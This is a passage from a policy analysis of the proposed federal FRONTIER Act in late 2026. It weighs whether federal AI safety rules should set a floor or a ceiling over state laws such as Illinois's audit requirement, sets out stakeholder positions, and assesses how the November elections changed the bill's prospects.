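On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would make Section 9 a minimum standard. It would override weaker state laws but leave "more protective" ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also require more incident reports and add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

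Illinois's audit rule shows how much the choice of text matters. The table assumes that each proposal becomes law on July 1, 2027.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan's revision, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's yearly audit, due from 2028 | Mostly unenforceable | Probably stands, if "new" means later in time | Stands if it protects more than the federal audit |
| A copy of Illinois's law that Ohio passes in 2028 | Mostly unenforceable | Void | Stands if it protects more than the federal audit |
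| A stricter audit that Illinois adopts in 2029 | Mostly unenforceable | Void | Stands |
| When states could enforce all of these rules | July 2030, unless Congress renews the ban | When Congress changes the law | Immediately, for any rule that protects more |

The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit closely resembles the one in Illinois, down to the rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Illinois's audit might therefore not count as more protective, in which case developers would need only the federal one. The public would lose little. Developers might need only one audit even without preemption, since Illinois accepts a federal standard with equivalent audits.

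Whether federal law sets a floor or a ceiling would mostly affect later state laws. The federal audit checks whether a large developer follows its safety plan, but only the very largest developers need a verifier to judge whether their safety measures are good enough. If federal law were a floor, Illinois could extend the verifier requirement to every developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The July bill would prevent Illinois from doing so, even if audits showed that mid-sized developers were following ineffective plans.

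### Who decides what is more protective

A state law that requires incident reports within 24 hours is clearly stricter than a federal law that allows 72. The comparison would be harder if Ohio required reports within 24 hours but only for incidents that injured someone. Its deadline would be stricter than the federal one, but its law would cover fewer incidents. A judge who compared the rules one by one might keep Ohio's deadline, while a judge who compared them as a whole would have to decide whether speed or coverage matters more.

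The public accounts of Trahan's revision do not explain who would make these comparisons. Federal law handles such comparisons in several ways. Under the Clean Air Act, California determines that its car standards are, taken together, at least as protective as the federal ones, and the EPA can reject that finding only if it is arbitrary. Federal medical privacy rules let "more stringent" state laws stand and define the phrase in some detail, giving courts a test to apply.

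If the Commerce Department decided whether state AI laws were weaker than federal law, an administration that opposed the state laws could void them by declaring them weaker. Courts would be more independent but slow, and developers would have to follow the disputed rules in the meantime or risk penalties. A workable compromise would let a state explain why its rule is more protective and let a federal court reject that explanation if it is unreasonable. Congress would also have to specify whether courts should compare single rules or whole laws.

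### Who supports which version

The bill's sponsors emphasized uniformity in July. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, welcomed clear standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", and Trahan said developers would get "a single, clear national standard to build on". Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the bill imperfect but wanted something that could pass this Congress and get the president's signature. Trahan switched to a floor sixteen days after the election, which had changed what the next Congress might pass.

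OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), even though the company had fought SB 1047. Mandatory federal rules could either set a minimum that states may exceed or prevent states from requiring more. OpenAI's request for a stronger SB 53 suggests that it does not object to every state rule.

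Trade groups mostly want a ceiling. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council supported the June draft. Broadband Breakfast notes that CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted in praise of the FRONTIER Act. CCIA's Matt Schruers told the December panel that preemption "for its own sake" was not the goal and that he wanted a harmonized national approach. A federal floor could come close to that if it were so strong that states saw no reason to add to it, but industry would have no guarantee that states wouldn't.

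Critics of the June draft objected to its preemption of state laws or thought its federal duties were too weak. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, who opposed any attempt to "tie the hands of states". Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called it "a generational mistake". The consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge also criticized the preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A federal floor that states could exceed would resolve the first complaint but not the second.

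The draft's wording supports the 203 state lawmakers' warning, quoted by Broadband Breakfast, that the tech industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the ban in court. Trahan's office believes the ban on regulating "development" covers a law on disclosing training data. If it does, companies could plausibly use the ban to challenge other laws that only partly concern how they build models. The July bill's list of three subjects would leave less room for such challenges.

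Some Republican state legislators do not share the White House's position. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, wants one national framework to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told NPR that she also dislikes patchworks and would welcome strong federal legislation, but that states must be able to pass laws until it exists. Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican state senator in Pennsylvania, said federal action "just takes too long". Paxton's view is compatible with a federal ceiling if Congress passes strong rules first.

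### Californians and other Americans

Ball and Rozenshtein's democratic objection to state rules assumes that Californians may weigh the risks of AI differently from other Americans. No known poll has asked both groups the same question, which would be the best test of that assumption. Nationally, a 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey found that 65 percent of people thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The share was 77 percent among Democrats and 53 percent among Republicans.

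Those figures allow a rough estimate for California, where Democrats won about 60 percent of the two-party vote in 2024. If Californians answered like members of the same party elsewhere, about 67 percent would think the government had done too little (0.6 × 77 + 0.4 × 53), only two points above the national figure. The estimate leaves out independents and any differences between Californians and the rest of their party. The survey question concerns AI regulation in general, so it doesn't measure how long people would delay a useful model to avoid a small chance of catastrophe.

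The near-copies of SB 53 in New York and Illinois are better evidence that legislators outside California share its approach to frontier safety. States might disagree more about a much stricter law, such as one that let the state block a model's release.

### What the November elections changed

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and they will have a 56–44 majority in the Senate. A permanent ceiling like the one in the July bill now looks unlikely to pass the House without large concessions. Even if every Democrat supported a floor, it would need at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and then President Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would take 290 representatives and 67 senators with every member voting, so about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join the Democrats.

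It is doubtful that Trump would sign Trahan's bill. The White House framework of March 2026 asked Congress to preempt burdensome state laws and opposed a new federal body to regulate AI broadly, as Lennett explains. Trahan's bill would set a federal floor that preempts few of those laws. Supporters could answer that an Under Secretary with narrow powers over a few developers is not a broad regulator.

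Voters gave Congress a reason to act but little guidance on which bill to pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, and many voters may have been thinking of their electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, but those measures do not address safety plans or preemption.

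The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. It had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no committee action from its introduction in July to early September. Trahan would have to introduce her version as a new bill, with or without Obernolte.

It will compete with a bill that Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, outlined in November. The outline has no binding wording, so it isn't yet clear how the bill would affect the Illinois audit or any other state rule. Beyer also co-chairs a new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety, which plans to help write AI bills. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat and wants federal safety standards with independent verification and whistleblower protection.

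Other proposals would give the federal government more direct control. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency exists. A bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. If Congress passed both Lieu's bill and the FRONTIER Act, it would have to reconcile them, because the FRONTIER Act would let federal officials stop a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders from the Secretary of Commerce.

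The elections may have a faster effect in the states. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and won full control of six more state governments. All three frontier safety laws came from states with Democratic governors, so more states may now pass one before Congress finishes a bill. Democrats also won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Trahan and Obernolte's July text would let those attorneys general enforce the federal rules, even in states that never pass a frontier law.
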